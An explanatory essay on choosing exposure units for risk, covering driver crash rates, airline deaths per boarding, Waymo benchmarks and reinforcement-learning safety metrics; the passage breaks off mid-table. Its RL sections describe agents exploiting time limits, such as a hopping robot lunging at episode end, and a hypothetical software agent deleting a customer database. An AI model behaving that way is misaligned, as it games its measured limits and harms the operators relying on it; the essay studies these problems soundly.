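A rate per mile compares drivers fairly only if each mile gives them about the same opportunity to crash. Chipman and colleagues tested this in Ontario, using yearly crash counts and survey estimates of how far and how long people drove. They calculated crash rates per driver, per unit of distance and per unit of driving time, by age, sex and region.

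Young men had high crash rates by both distance and driving time. Older women had high rates per kilometre, but men and women over 60 had very similar rates per hour of driving. Chipman and colleagues concluded that time explains crash risk better than distance when drivers differ widely in where and how they drive. Someone who covers few kilometres in an hour is usually on streets with more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians, where each kilometre takes longer and brings more chances to crash.

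The US figures support this less strongly. The death rate for women aged 70 and over is 108% higher per mile than for women in their sixties, and still 64% higher per minute. Part of the remaining gap may come from frailty, since an older driver is more likely to die in a given crash. The Ontario study included nonfatal crashes, so frailty would have affected its results less.

People who drive little have more crashes per mile than people who drive a lot, a related pattern that road-safety researchers call the *low-mileage bias*. Rolison and Moutari cite a study by Langford and colleagues in which the crash rate of low-mileage drivers was six times that of high-mileage drivers. Older drivers had more crashes per mile than other age groups among low-mileage drivers, but not among people who drove medium or long distances.

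Road type is a better general explanation for the higher rates among low-mileage drivers than impairment is. People who drive little drive mostly in towns, while people who drive a lot add most of their extra miles on freeways, which have no junctions or oncoming traffic. Impairment may also contribute, because people with poor eyesight or failing memory cut back on driving, which raises the share of impaired drivers in the low-mileage group. But Langford and colleagues found higher rates among low-mileage drivers of every age, including ages at which such impairments are uncommon.

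Suppose every driver has four crashes per million miles in town and one per million on freeways. One person drives 3,000 miles a year in town and 1,000 on freeways, and another drives 3,000 in town and 12,000 on freeways.

| | Low-mileage driver | High-mileage driver |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| Expected crashes a year | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| Crashes per million miles | 3.25 | 1.6 |

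The two drive equally well on every road, but their different road mix gives one twice the other's crash rate per mile. This is well short of Langford's factor of six. If drivers report their own mileage, errors could add to the difference in crash rates, because those who underestimate their mileage are placed in the low-mileage group with an inflated crash rate.

Rolison and Moutari propose to correct for road type with an index they call risk-exposure density:

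density = (minutes driven ÷ miles driven) × number of trips.

The index is high for people who make many slow trips, which the researchers take as a sign of urban driving. When density is the denominator, the death rate is only 22% higher for women aged 70 and over than for women in their sixties, and the difference for men is 9%. The researchers conclude that measuring risk by mileage alone may have exaggerated the dangers of driving in old age.

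The direction of that correction is plausible, but its size is doubtful. If a driver doubles the length of every trip at the same speed, the index stays the same because minutes and miles both double, as though the extra distance carried no risk. The index also rises if someone drives slowly on an open road, so some of what it counts as exposure may reflect how the person drives. Separate crash rates for each type of road would address the problem more directly, but they require knowing where each group drives, which the travel surveys did not record.

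### Deaths per boarding

The objection to measuring risk per mile is stronger for airline passengers. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that a flight's danger has almost nothing to do with its length. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, examined the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents from 1987 to 2006. Only one was cruising when the emergency began. The 15 flights averaged 626 miles, compared with 750 miles for all scheduled US domestic jet flights.

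Fifteen accidents is a small sample, but worldwide figures show the same pattern. American Scientist's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* cites a Boeing study of 7,071 airline deaths between 1991 and 2000, 95% of which occurred during takeoff and climb or descent and landing. If cruising accounts for 5% of the risk on an ordinary flight, a flight with five times as much cruising has 1.2 times the risk, whereas a rate per mile or per hour would give nearly five times the risk.

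In Barnett's example, a traveller who flies from Montreal to Vancouver with stops at Toronto and Calgary covers almost the same distance and spends about the same time in the air as one who flies nonstop, but takes off and lands three times and so runs about three times the risk. Miles and flight hours don't show this difference, and neither does the average flight used in aircraft certification.

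Barnett changed his mind about the best alternative. In 2007 he favoured death risk per flight, which is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight and a seat at random will be killed. Each crash is weighted by the share of its passengers who die, so a crash that kills everyone counts as one and a crash that kills a quarter counts as a quarter, however full the airplane was.

Barnett later switched to deaths per boarding, the number of passengers killed divided by the number carried. In slides titled *Airline Safety*, he explains that passengers don't choose flights at random, because more of them are on large airplanes. From 2008 to 2017, flights with deaths carried an average of 62 passengers, compared with 102 for all flights. Counting every flight equally therefore overstated the risk to passengers, which Barnett says took him 40 years to recognize. For the richest countries, counting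 flights equally gave a risk of 1 in 21.6 million per flight, compared with 1 in 28.8 million per boarding.

Switching from death risk per flight to deaths per boarding makes the statistic more sensitive to chance differences in how full the airplanes were. If a Boeing 737 hits a mountain, 150 people or 50 may die depending on how many seats the airline sold, although the failure is the same. Deaths per boarding still gives the better estimate of what passengers have experienced.

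MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports the latest figures, from a 2024 paper by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings from 2018 to 2022, compared with one for every 7.9 million from 2008 to 2017 and one for every 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. In the two safest groups of countries, the recent risk was about 1 in 80 million. The China Eastern crash of 2022 accounts for 123 of the 153 deaths in those countries. Without it, the risk would have been about 1 in 400 million.

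The unit matters less for tracking one country's airlines over time. Barnett calculated nine measures for US domestic flights in each year from 1987 to 2006 and correlated eight of them with the ninth, death risk per flight. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rise and fall together.

| What is counted | Denominator | Correlation with death risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger deaths | Million passengers carried | 0.56 |
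| Passenger deaths | 100 million passenger miles | 0.57 |
| Fatal accidents | Million departures | 0.41 |
| Fatal accidents | Million flight hours | 0.35 |
| All accidents | Million departures | −0.18 |
| All accidents | Million flight hours | −0.13 |

Within each pair, the exposure unit makes little difference, probably because the average length of a flight changes slowly from year to year. The definition of failure matters much more, and years with more accidents even tended to have a slightly lower death risk. The exposure unit becomes important when comparing routes, airlines or kinds of transport with very different trip lengths.

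### One airline record in several units

In May 2026 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University released *Comparative Risk Metrics for U.S. Commercial Aviation*, a report by the mathematician Mihhail Berezovski. It compares airline travel with other activities per passenger mile, per trip or event, per hour, per year and over a lifetime. According to AviationPros, the data run from 2016 to 2025, though some series end earlier. The university centre that published the report receives money from Boeing but says Boeing took no part in the study.

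Berezovski puts the risk of US airline travel at one death per 90.9 billion passenger miles. Avgeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective* also gives his figure of one death per 97 million boardings. Dividing the miles by the boardings gives about 940 miles per boarding, a believable length for a US flight, so the two figures are consistent.

Airlines are safer than cars in every unit, but the margin varies widely from one unit to another. Cars and other light vehicles have 6.9 deaths per billion passenger miles. The last two rows of the table convert the report's rates, assuming that cars average 30 mph, airliners average 500 mph and a car trip is 10 miles long.

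| Exposure unit | Risk by car as a multiple of risk by airline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Year | More than 5,800 | Reported |
| Passenger mile | More than 600 | Reported |
| Hour | About 40 | Converted |
| Trip | About 7 | Converted |

The multiple per year is the largest because it reflects both how dangerous each mode is and how much people use it, and people travel much further by car than by air. The multiple per trip is the smallest because an airline trip covers nearly 100 times the distance of a car trip. On these figures, one airline trip carries the same risk as travelling a mile and a half by car.

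Each comparison suits a different practical question. A family deciding whether to drive or fly to a city 900 miles away should use the per-mile multiple, because the distance is fixed. Someone more afraid of this afternoon's flight than of the drive to work should compare the risk per trip. A health department deciding where it could save the most lives needs the yearly figure. Embry-Riddle also notes that the right measure depends on the question, and presents the agreement among the measures as evidence that aviation's safety does not depend on the method. The ranking does hold across the measures, but "hundreds of times safer" is true only for some of them.

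### What an automated mile includes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its crash rates per million miles alongside a benchmark for human drivers. Through December 2025, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver and had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.90.

Waymo updated the record in September 2026. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the same reduction as 82%. Together these figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for the human benchmark. Deaths would be a poor basis for this comparison because, at the national rate of 1.10 per 100 million vehicle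 miles, 271 million miles of human driving would result in only about three.

Waymo calls its miles "rider-only", meaning that no human driver is in the car, though the car may have no rider either. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. On these miles, the cars are on their way to a pickup, returning to a depot or waiting for the next request.

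Miles driven without a passenger weaken the argument that distance is the service delivered. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, 0.71 injury crashes per million miles would be about 1.4 per million miles with a passenger. The rate over all miles is the right one for judging how well the software drives, since an empty car can still hit a cyclist. The rate per mile with a passenger better measures the harm a city accepts for each mile that robotaxis carry people, but comparing it with private cars would require allowing for the miles private cars drive to fetch or drop off passengers.

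Empty miles can also lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. If an empty robotaxi hits a lamp post, the crash may not count as an injury crash because nobody was inside. Separate injury rates for occupied and empty miles would show how large this effect is.

The crashes in the numerator have to match the miles in the denominator. Both cars in a two-car collision have contributed miles to the total, so Waymo compares its record with the number of crashed human-driven *vehicles* per mile. Using the number of crashes would count that collision once and make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its legally parked cars, because police record parked cars as fixed objects and a parked car adds no miles.

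### Matching by road and place

A mile in one city can be several times as dangerous as a mile in another. The table gives Waymo's figures through December 2025 for crashes with a reported injury.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 | 0.58 | 1.98 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 53.5 | 0.77 | 7.47 |
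| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| Austin | 10.7 | 0.65 | 3.34 |
| All four | 170.7 | 0.71 | 3.90 |

The human benchmark for injury crashes per mile is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A fleet that matched the human rate in each city would have 2.5 injury crashes per million miles if it drove 90% of its miles in Phoenix, and 6.9 if it drove 90% in San Francisco. Compared with a single national average, the same fleet could look good or bad depending only on how its miles were split between the two cities.

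Matching solves this by asking how many crashes human drivers would have had if they had driven the fleet's miles. Analysts divide the territory into areas and calculate

benchmark = sum over areas of (share of the fleet's miles in the area × human crash rate there).

Applying the formula to the four areas in the table gives the overall benchmark of 3.90. Waymo also adjusts this way within cities, because crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, where a ride-hailing service may do much of its driving.

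Comparisons also need to match the type of road. Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the types of road its service uses and excludes freeways. Freeways add many human miles but relatively few crashes, so including them would lower the human crash rate and make a fleet that drives only on city streets look worse by comparison, just as the low-mileage bias does for people who drive little.

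*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues, builds its benchmarks from state mileage totals and police-reported crashes. It covers 56.7 million miles and compares 11 types of crash separately. This shows which types account for a difference in the overall rate, but they all share the same denominator, so a mile on an empty street with no junctions still counts as exposure to an intersection crash.

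Other researchers compare automated cars with similar drivers or vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes how Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Uber drivers are a better match than private motorists in one respect, since they also drive around without passengers. The paper also describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which adjusted the human benchmark by zip code. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in general, and limiting the comparison to drivers of recent cars with modern safety technology changed this only slightly, to 86%.

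Matching by place alone does not adjust for the hour, and two cars on the same street face different risks at noon on a Tuesday and at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Smaller areas and time slots would give a closer match, but each would contain fewer human crashes and so give a noisier rate. Waymo also notes that the share of crashes that go unreported may vary between localities, so some of the gap between San Francisco and Phoenix could reflect differences in reporting rather than danger.

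Another option is to do without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars. This avoids errors in the mileage, but shares of crashes are hard to interpret without a rate. In Waymo's data, rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 15% of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's cars still have 44% fewer of these crashes per mile than expected from human drivers, which the shares alone would not show. The share is high because other types, especially crashes at intersections, fell much further.

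## Per episode: reinforcement learning and the missing natural episode length

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to earn more reward. Researchers usually report failures per episode, a run of steps from a starting state to an ending or a reset. Their failures range from a fall that ends the run to a brief touch of an object the agent should have avoided, so only some resemble catastrophes.

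### Why researchers count by episode

Training is divided into episodes. An agent stuck in one corner of a maze learns little by staying there, so the researcher stops it after a set number of steps and returns it to a starting point. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that these resets give the agent more varied experience. The algorithm adds up the rewards from each episode to get the return, and tries to raise the average return. If unsafe behaviour is assigned a cost, it is convenient to add up the costs over the same episode and limit the average total.

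Episodes also suit failures that prevent further attempts. A four-legged robot that falls while learning to run, for example, may be too damaged to try again. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) ends an episode at any catastrophic failure and limits the probability of such a failure per episode. Each episode can then contain at most one failure, so the expected number of failures per episode equals the probability of failure.

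The episode makes most sense as a unit for tasks with a real end. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, give the example of a robot that walks from a starting point to an end point. Many earlier methods required good performance only in total over many episodes, so an agent could perform well in early episodes to make up for risky experiments later. Li and colleagues require acceptable performance in every episode, because 49 good walks don't help a robot that breaks a leg on the fiftieth. Their requirement concerns expected reward rather than catastrophe, but the argument applies at least as well to irreversible damage.

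An episode of this kind is a trip, and the case for counting such trips resembles Barnett's case for counting airline boardings. A delivery robot's customer cares how many deliveries fail. The length of a delivery depends on the distance to the door, which the robot's developer does not choose.

### Meeting a target by shortening the episode

Many tasks have no such end. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers often use as a test, runs until it reaches an arbitrary time limit. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the default limit is 1,000 steps in the versions for two common simulators, PyBullet and MuJoCo.

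Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 10⁻⁶ per step. Its failure rate per episode then depends on where the researcher cuts.

| Steps per episode | Chance of failure per episode | Episodes in a billion steps | Expected failures in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 million | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |

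A developer with a target of one failure in 2,000 episodes misses it with 1,000-step episodes and meets it with 500-step episodes, even though the agent and its failure rate per step are the same.

Shorter episodes do prevent failures if the hazard rises during an episode. For instance, a robot may slowly drift towards a wall, and each reset moves it back to the middle of the room. The resets cause the improvement, so it lasts only if somebody keeps resetting the robot just as often once it is in use.

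A time limit can also change how the agent behaves. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as possible in a fixed time and let it observe how much time remained. It learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain extra distance, which they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but a count of failures within the episode doesn't include this fall because it would have come just after the episode ended.

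Their simplest example has two states. The agent can wait in the first for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1, but the second is a trap with a penalty of 1 at every later step. If an episode has T steps, the best plan is to wait for T − 1 steps and jump on the last, so that the agent collects its reward and the episode ends before any penalty. In another example, a driver in a slow queue can stay in line, with a 50% chance of moving up a place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision. An agent that can observe the time left learns to choose between them based on that time and the distance to its exit, so its hazard per step depends on the deadline.

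For tasks with no natural end, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the time limit as an interruption. When an episode runs out of time, the algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, so the agent gains nothing by sacrificing later rewards. With this change, a hopping robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Training episode length was therefore a poor guide to how long the robot could hop before failing. *Learning to Locomote* also reports large improvements from this treatment and warns that researchers often overlook it or leave it undocumented.

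### Safety Gym's limit of 25

Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without doing anything unsafe. Each step the robot spends in a danger zone or touching a fragile vase adds a cost of 1. The experiments limit the average cost per episode to 25, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an average of one step in 40 can be unsafe. With 500-step episodes, the same limit would allow one in 20.

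These costs are far from catastrophes, since the episode continues after each one. Ray and colleagues write that robots should never injure people while learning, so the limit of 25 per episode is better understood as a test of whether an algorithm can keep to a budget than as an acceptable number of injuries.

For training as a whole, Ray and colleagues switch to a rate per step, which they call the cost rate. It is the total cost during training divided by the total number of steps. They use it partly because it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They admit that the comparison is imperfect if the lengths are very different, because a long run can dilute a bad start.

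An average cost can also hide how the costs are distributed. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that it treats rare, severe trouble like frequent, mild trouble, and propose also measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. In Safety Gym, a robot that sits in a danger zone for 25 steps incurs the same cost as one that brushes against 25 vases.

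Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, show that a method can meet a safety limit on average and still exceed it in many episodes. They allowed at most 10% of steps to be dangerous. In a task where a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals, a standard method averaged 9.8% at the end of training but exceeded the limit in 47 of 100 test episodes. Their method, which applies the limit separately to every starting state from which safe behaviour is possible, averaged 6.1% and exceeded the limit in 8 of 100.

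Only a limit of zero means the same for any episode length. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this limit for all ten of the existing methods that it tests in Safety Gymnasium, another collection of simulated safety tasks. But episode length can still affect the score of a method that doesn't reach zero. If unsafe steps occur independently at a rate of one per 1,000 steps, 37% of 1,000-step episodes have none, compared with 61% of 500-step episodes. A score based on the share of episodes without unsafe steps therefore improves when episodes get shorter.

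### A discount factor as a chance of ending

Many algorithms give later rewards and costs less weight than earlier ones. They multiply each reward or cost t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The sum then stays finite even if the agent runs forever, which appears to remove the need for an episode length.

In fact the discount factor supplies a length of its own. Imagine that after every step the run continues with probability γ and stops with probability 1 − γ. The chance that it is still going after t steps is γᵗ, so a cost at that point has a probability of γᵗ of ever being incurred. Adding up discounted costs over an endless run therefore gives the same result as adding up full costs over a run that stops at random. The average length of that run is

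1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

A discount factor of 0.99 implies a run of 100 steps on average, and 0.999 implies 1,000. For a robot that chooses an action every 0.008 seconds, 100 steps last 0.8 seconds.

Ma and colleagues needed this conversion because their algorithm works with discounted costs, whereas their safety requirement was a frequency. If dangerous steps are spread evenly through an episode of N steps and make up a share f of them, the discounted cost is

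f × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

With N = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, γᴺ is negligible (about 0.00004), so the limit of 10% dangerous steps becomes 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

This limit of 10 is four times as lax as Safety Gym's limit of 25, despite being the lower number. It is discounted and allows 100 dangerous steps in an episode of 1,000, while Safety Gym's limit is undiscounted and allows 25.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of even spacing. If the 100 dangerous steps all come at the start of the episode, their discounted cost is 63, more than six times the limit. If they all come at the end, it is 0.007. With this discount factor, a cost at step 1,000 counts about 1/23,000 as much as the same cost at the start. Such discounting may be reasonable for wear on a motor, but not for deaths, which are just as serious a few seconds later.

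In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) base a safety requirement on the random ending. Each unsafe step lowers the chance that the run continues, and the agent must keep its chance of surviving to a randomly chosen time above some level. They developed the method for limits that apply at every step, such as the torque on a joint, where it makes little sense to let the agent exceed the limit later because it stayed well below it earlier. They consider a cost budget the natural choice for quantities that add up, such as fuel.

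The implied length still determines how strict the requirement is. With a small constant hazard h per step, the chance of failing by the random time is about h/(1 − γ). A requirement of 99.9% survival therefore permits a hazard of about 10⁻⁵ per step if γ is 0.99, but only about 10⁻⁶ if γ is 0.999. Researchers often choose the discount factor to help the agent learn, and that choice can change the permitted hazard tenfold.

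Milosevic and colleagues also prove that survival and cumulative cost can be completely unrelated. If one run in 100 fails, survival is about 99% whether that run does 10 units of damage or 10,000, but the average cost is 1,000 times as high in the second case. A survival requirement is suitable when all failures are equally bad, but it needs a separate measure of severity when some are much worse.

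### A guarantee that weakens with every step

Episode length also matters when engineers try to prove that an agent is safe. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) start with a fairly safe policy and ask how much risk a faster or more capable policy could add.

They first run the safe policy for N test episodes. If no episode breaks the safety rule, they can say with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ that the chance of a violation per episode is at most ε. To be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 clean episodes.

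The new policy may then choose any action at most α times as often as the safe policy would in the same situation. An episode of T steps contains T choices, so any particular sequence of events can become at most αᵀ times as likely. Adding up all the sequences that break the rule gives

risk of the new policy per episode ≤ risk of the safe policy per episode × αᵀ.

Suppose α is 1.01, so no action becomes more than 1% likelier, and the safe policy breaks the rule in at most one episode in 1,000.

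| Steps per episode | Multiplier αᵀ | Upper limit on the risk per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 2.70 | 0.27% |
| 500 | 145 | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 20,959 | None (the formula exceeds 100%) |

The guarantee becomes uninformative after about 700 steps. To keep the multiplier at 2 over 1,000 steps, α would have to be about 1.0007, which leaves the new policy almost no freedom to differ from the old one. Cloete and colleagues say that their limit suits tasks with short episodes, and that other limits in the literature grow similarly.

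This growth comes from the proof, which assumes that the new policy makes every dangerous choice as often as the rules permit. The actual risk may be far lower, and for an agent with a small constant hazard it would grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. But a developer who has to show a regulator a proven figure has one more reason to define short episodes.

### When nothing resets the agent

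A warehouse robot or a thermostat that works all year has no episodes. For a language-model agent that maintains a company's software, an episode could end when the agent finishes a reply or completes a task, when the operator clears its working memory, or when someone shuts it down. Suppose that in a month such an agent completes 50 tasks in 400 sessions and once deletes a customer database. Its catastrophe rate is one per 50 tasks or one per 400 sessions, and the operator could halve the per-session rate by starting new sessions twice as often. Sizing each task by the time a human would need for it avoids that problem but raises others.

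Starting a new session also resets much less than a reset in training does. A simulator puts both the robot and the room back as they were. A new session may clear the agent's memory, but it doesn't restore a database the agent has deleted.

One alternative to measuring failures per episode is the long-run average per step, which Ray and colleagues use for their cost rate. This works well for failures that the agent survives, such as bumping into furniture, because the total keeps growing with the number of steps. It doesn't work for a failure that can happen only once. If an agent destroys itself on its tenth step, its average approaches zero as the number of steps grows, which is the same average as for an agent that never fails. The average is useful again if someone repairs or replaces the agent after each failure.

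Engineers who build walking robots often use the mean time to failure instead. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, point out that a robot on randomly uneven ground will often be certain to fall eventually. The chance of ever falling is then 100% for good and bad walkers alike, but the average number of footsteps before a fall can still distinguish them.

Their simplest machine is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim that rolls downhill, landing on one spoke after another. The slope under each footstep is random, with an average of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The wheel fails when it no longer has enough speed to get over the next spoke. Byl and Tedrake divide its possible speeds into 250 values and work out the chance of moving from each speed to every other in one footstep. For each speed i, the expected number of footsteps left, mᵢ, then follows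 from

mᵢ = 1 + the average of m over the states that may come next,

where m is zero once the wheel has failed. Solving these equations together gives about 643,600 footsteps.

The answer is almost the same for every starting speed because the effect of the starting speed fades quickly. Even the slowest-fading part of that effect shrinks by about half with each footstep. Once the effect has faded, the hazard is practically constant at one in 643,600 per footstep. Restarting the wheel every 1,000 footsteps would hardly make it safer, but its operator could then report that 99.8% of episodes ended without a failure.

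With a constant hazard, the mean time to failure is one divided by the failure rate. Like the robot taxi's 76 years, it is only an average, and about a tenth of such wheels would stop within their first 68,000 footsteps.

Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, applied the method to a simulated two-legged robot controlled by a neural network. On flat ground without disturbances, the conditions it was trained in, the robot appeared never to fall. When they gave it a sharp push in 60% of its gait cycles, it lasted about 32 steps on average. With pushes in 20% of cycles, it lasted about 117. The number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the drop in push frequency, which suggests counting failures per push. Any mean time to failure therefore needs a description of the test conditions.

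The mean time to failure can also hide early failures. An agent that fails immediately half the time and otherwise lasts two million steps has a mean of a million steps, the same as an agent with a constant hazard of 10⁻⁶ per step. Over the first 1,000 steps, the first agent has a 50% chance of failing and the second has a 0.1% chance. An agent with a 1% chance of failing on its first day and no chance afterwards has an infinite mean time to failure.

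Stating the probability of failure over a fixed mission avoids both problems. The mission might be a work shift, a year of service or the length of a contract. Suppose the agent with a hazard of 10⁻⁶ per step takes 10 steps a second. A 1,000-step episode lasts 100 seconds, and the agent fails in one of every 1,000 episodes. In an eight-hour shift it takes 288,000 steps and has a 25% chance of failing, which is a figure an employer can use directly.

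A mission is an episode whose length somebody has to justify. A developer may be able to halve a training episode without anyone noticing, but a robot bought for eight-hour shifts still has to work for eight hours. However, a failure rate per eight-hour mission doesn't cover the ninth hour, and an agent that learns when its mission ends may act recklessly just before then because the consequences would come afterward. A limit on risk over the agent's whole life would be better if it will run indefinitely or if its worst failure would be permanent.

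### Bounding the risk over an agent's whole life

Under a whole-life limit, the chance that the agent ever fails must stay below some level, say 1%, however long it runs. No constant hazard can satisfy this limit, because even at 10⁻⁹ per step, failure becomes practically certain after enough steps, so the hazard has to keep falling.

Let hₜ be the hazard at step t. The chance of ever failing is at most the sum of all the hₜ, just as the taxi fleet's chance of a catastrophe is at most the sum of the taxis' chances. So the agent meets a whole-life limit of 1% if the hazard falls fast enough that the hₜ add up to no more than 1%.

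If the sum of the hazards hₜ is infinite, failure is certain. The chance of surviving is the product of the factors 1 − hₜ, and each factor is at most exp(−hₜ), so the chance of surviving a given number of steps is at most exp(−sum so far), which approaches zero as the sum grows. If the sum is finite, the agent has some chance of surviving forever, provided that no single step is certain to fail. From some step onwards, the remaining hazards add up to less than a half, so an agent that reaches that step has at least a 50% chance of surviving everything after it.

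Hazards of c/t and c/t² both approach zero, but only c/t² has a finite sum, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.645 while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The table compares both hazards, with c = 0.01, to a constant hazard of 10⁻⁶.

| Steps completed | Constant 10⁻⁶ | 0.01/t | 0.01/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7% | 1.6% |
| 1 million | 63% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 19% | 1.6% |
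| 1 trillion | Practically 100% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |

The agent with a constant hazard is the safest for the first 1,000 steps and the most dangerous after a million. The agent with a hazard of 0.01/t will certainly fail if it runs forever, but its chance of having failed reaches 50% only after about 10³⁰ steps. For any real machine, whether the hazards sum to a finite number matters less than the total risk over the longest life it could plausibly have. Requiring a finite sum is still useful because it rules out the common assumption that a small enough constant hazard is safe for an agent with no end date.

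A hazard can keep falling only if the agent becomes more careful or learns what is dangerous, and the agent cannot learn about a permanent catastrophe by causing one. Two lines of theoretical work rely on a mentor, usually a human, whose behaviour the agent can treat as acceptable.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst among the explanations of the world that it still finds plausible. With a probability as close to one as its designers want, it avoids causing kinds of events that have never happened before, without needing a definition of which events are bad. It also earns at least as much reward as its mentor. The guarantee does not depend on an episode length or assume that the world has a finite number of states, but it does not cover types of accident that have already happened. The agent is also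 an idealisation that could be computed only for very simple sets of explanations.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to maximise the survival product, which is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. The paper first shows that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

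The outlook is better if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approaches zero, and so does the gap between its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. Because that gap covers the entire run, the agent's average extra risk per round has to fall faster than one divided by the number of rounds if the mentor is nearly safe.

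*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings. The agent follows its usual learning algorithm in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. It learns about danger only from the mentor's answers, because it can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

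These guarantees are relative to the mentor, whereas a whole-life limit is absolute. If the mentor has a constant hazard of 10⁻⁶ per step, an agent that copies it perfectly has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within a million steps. To limit that chance to 1%, the agent would need a mentor whose hazard averages no more than about 10⁻⁸ per step.

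## Per decision: steps, queries and triggering events

Researchers can make an episode any length, so a natural alternative is to count failures per step, or decision. A self-driving car may make ten decisions a second. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is usually a query, meaning one request and the model's reply. The failures counted this way range in severity from fatal crashes to dropped cups and wrong answers.

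### Advantages of counting decisions

A policy affects the world only through its decisions, so a failure rate per decision describes the policy more directly than a rate per mile, which also depends on the vehicle's speed. Trip length doesn't matter either, because a delivery robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour whether its deliveries are short or long.

Decisions are also easy to sample. Engineers can take a recorded moment of driving, feed the sensor data to the software and check its response without repeating the trip. This works better for perception than for planning. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) draw this distinction in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They propose testing perception on recordings of human drivers, because a car's own driving style has little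 effect on the scenes its sensors record. They argue that recordings cannot test planning the same way, because other road users react to what the car does.

### Converting an hourly target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the risk of a fatal accident to be at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, a thousandth of their estimate for human drivers. Their software makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, or 36,000 an hour, so the permitted rate per decision is

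10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

A controller that decides more often needs a lower rate per decision for the same hourly risk.

| Decisions per second | Decisions per hour | Permitted failures per decision |
|---|---|---|
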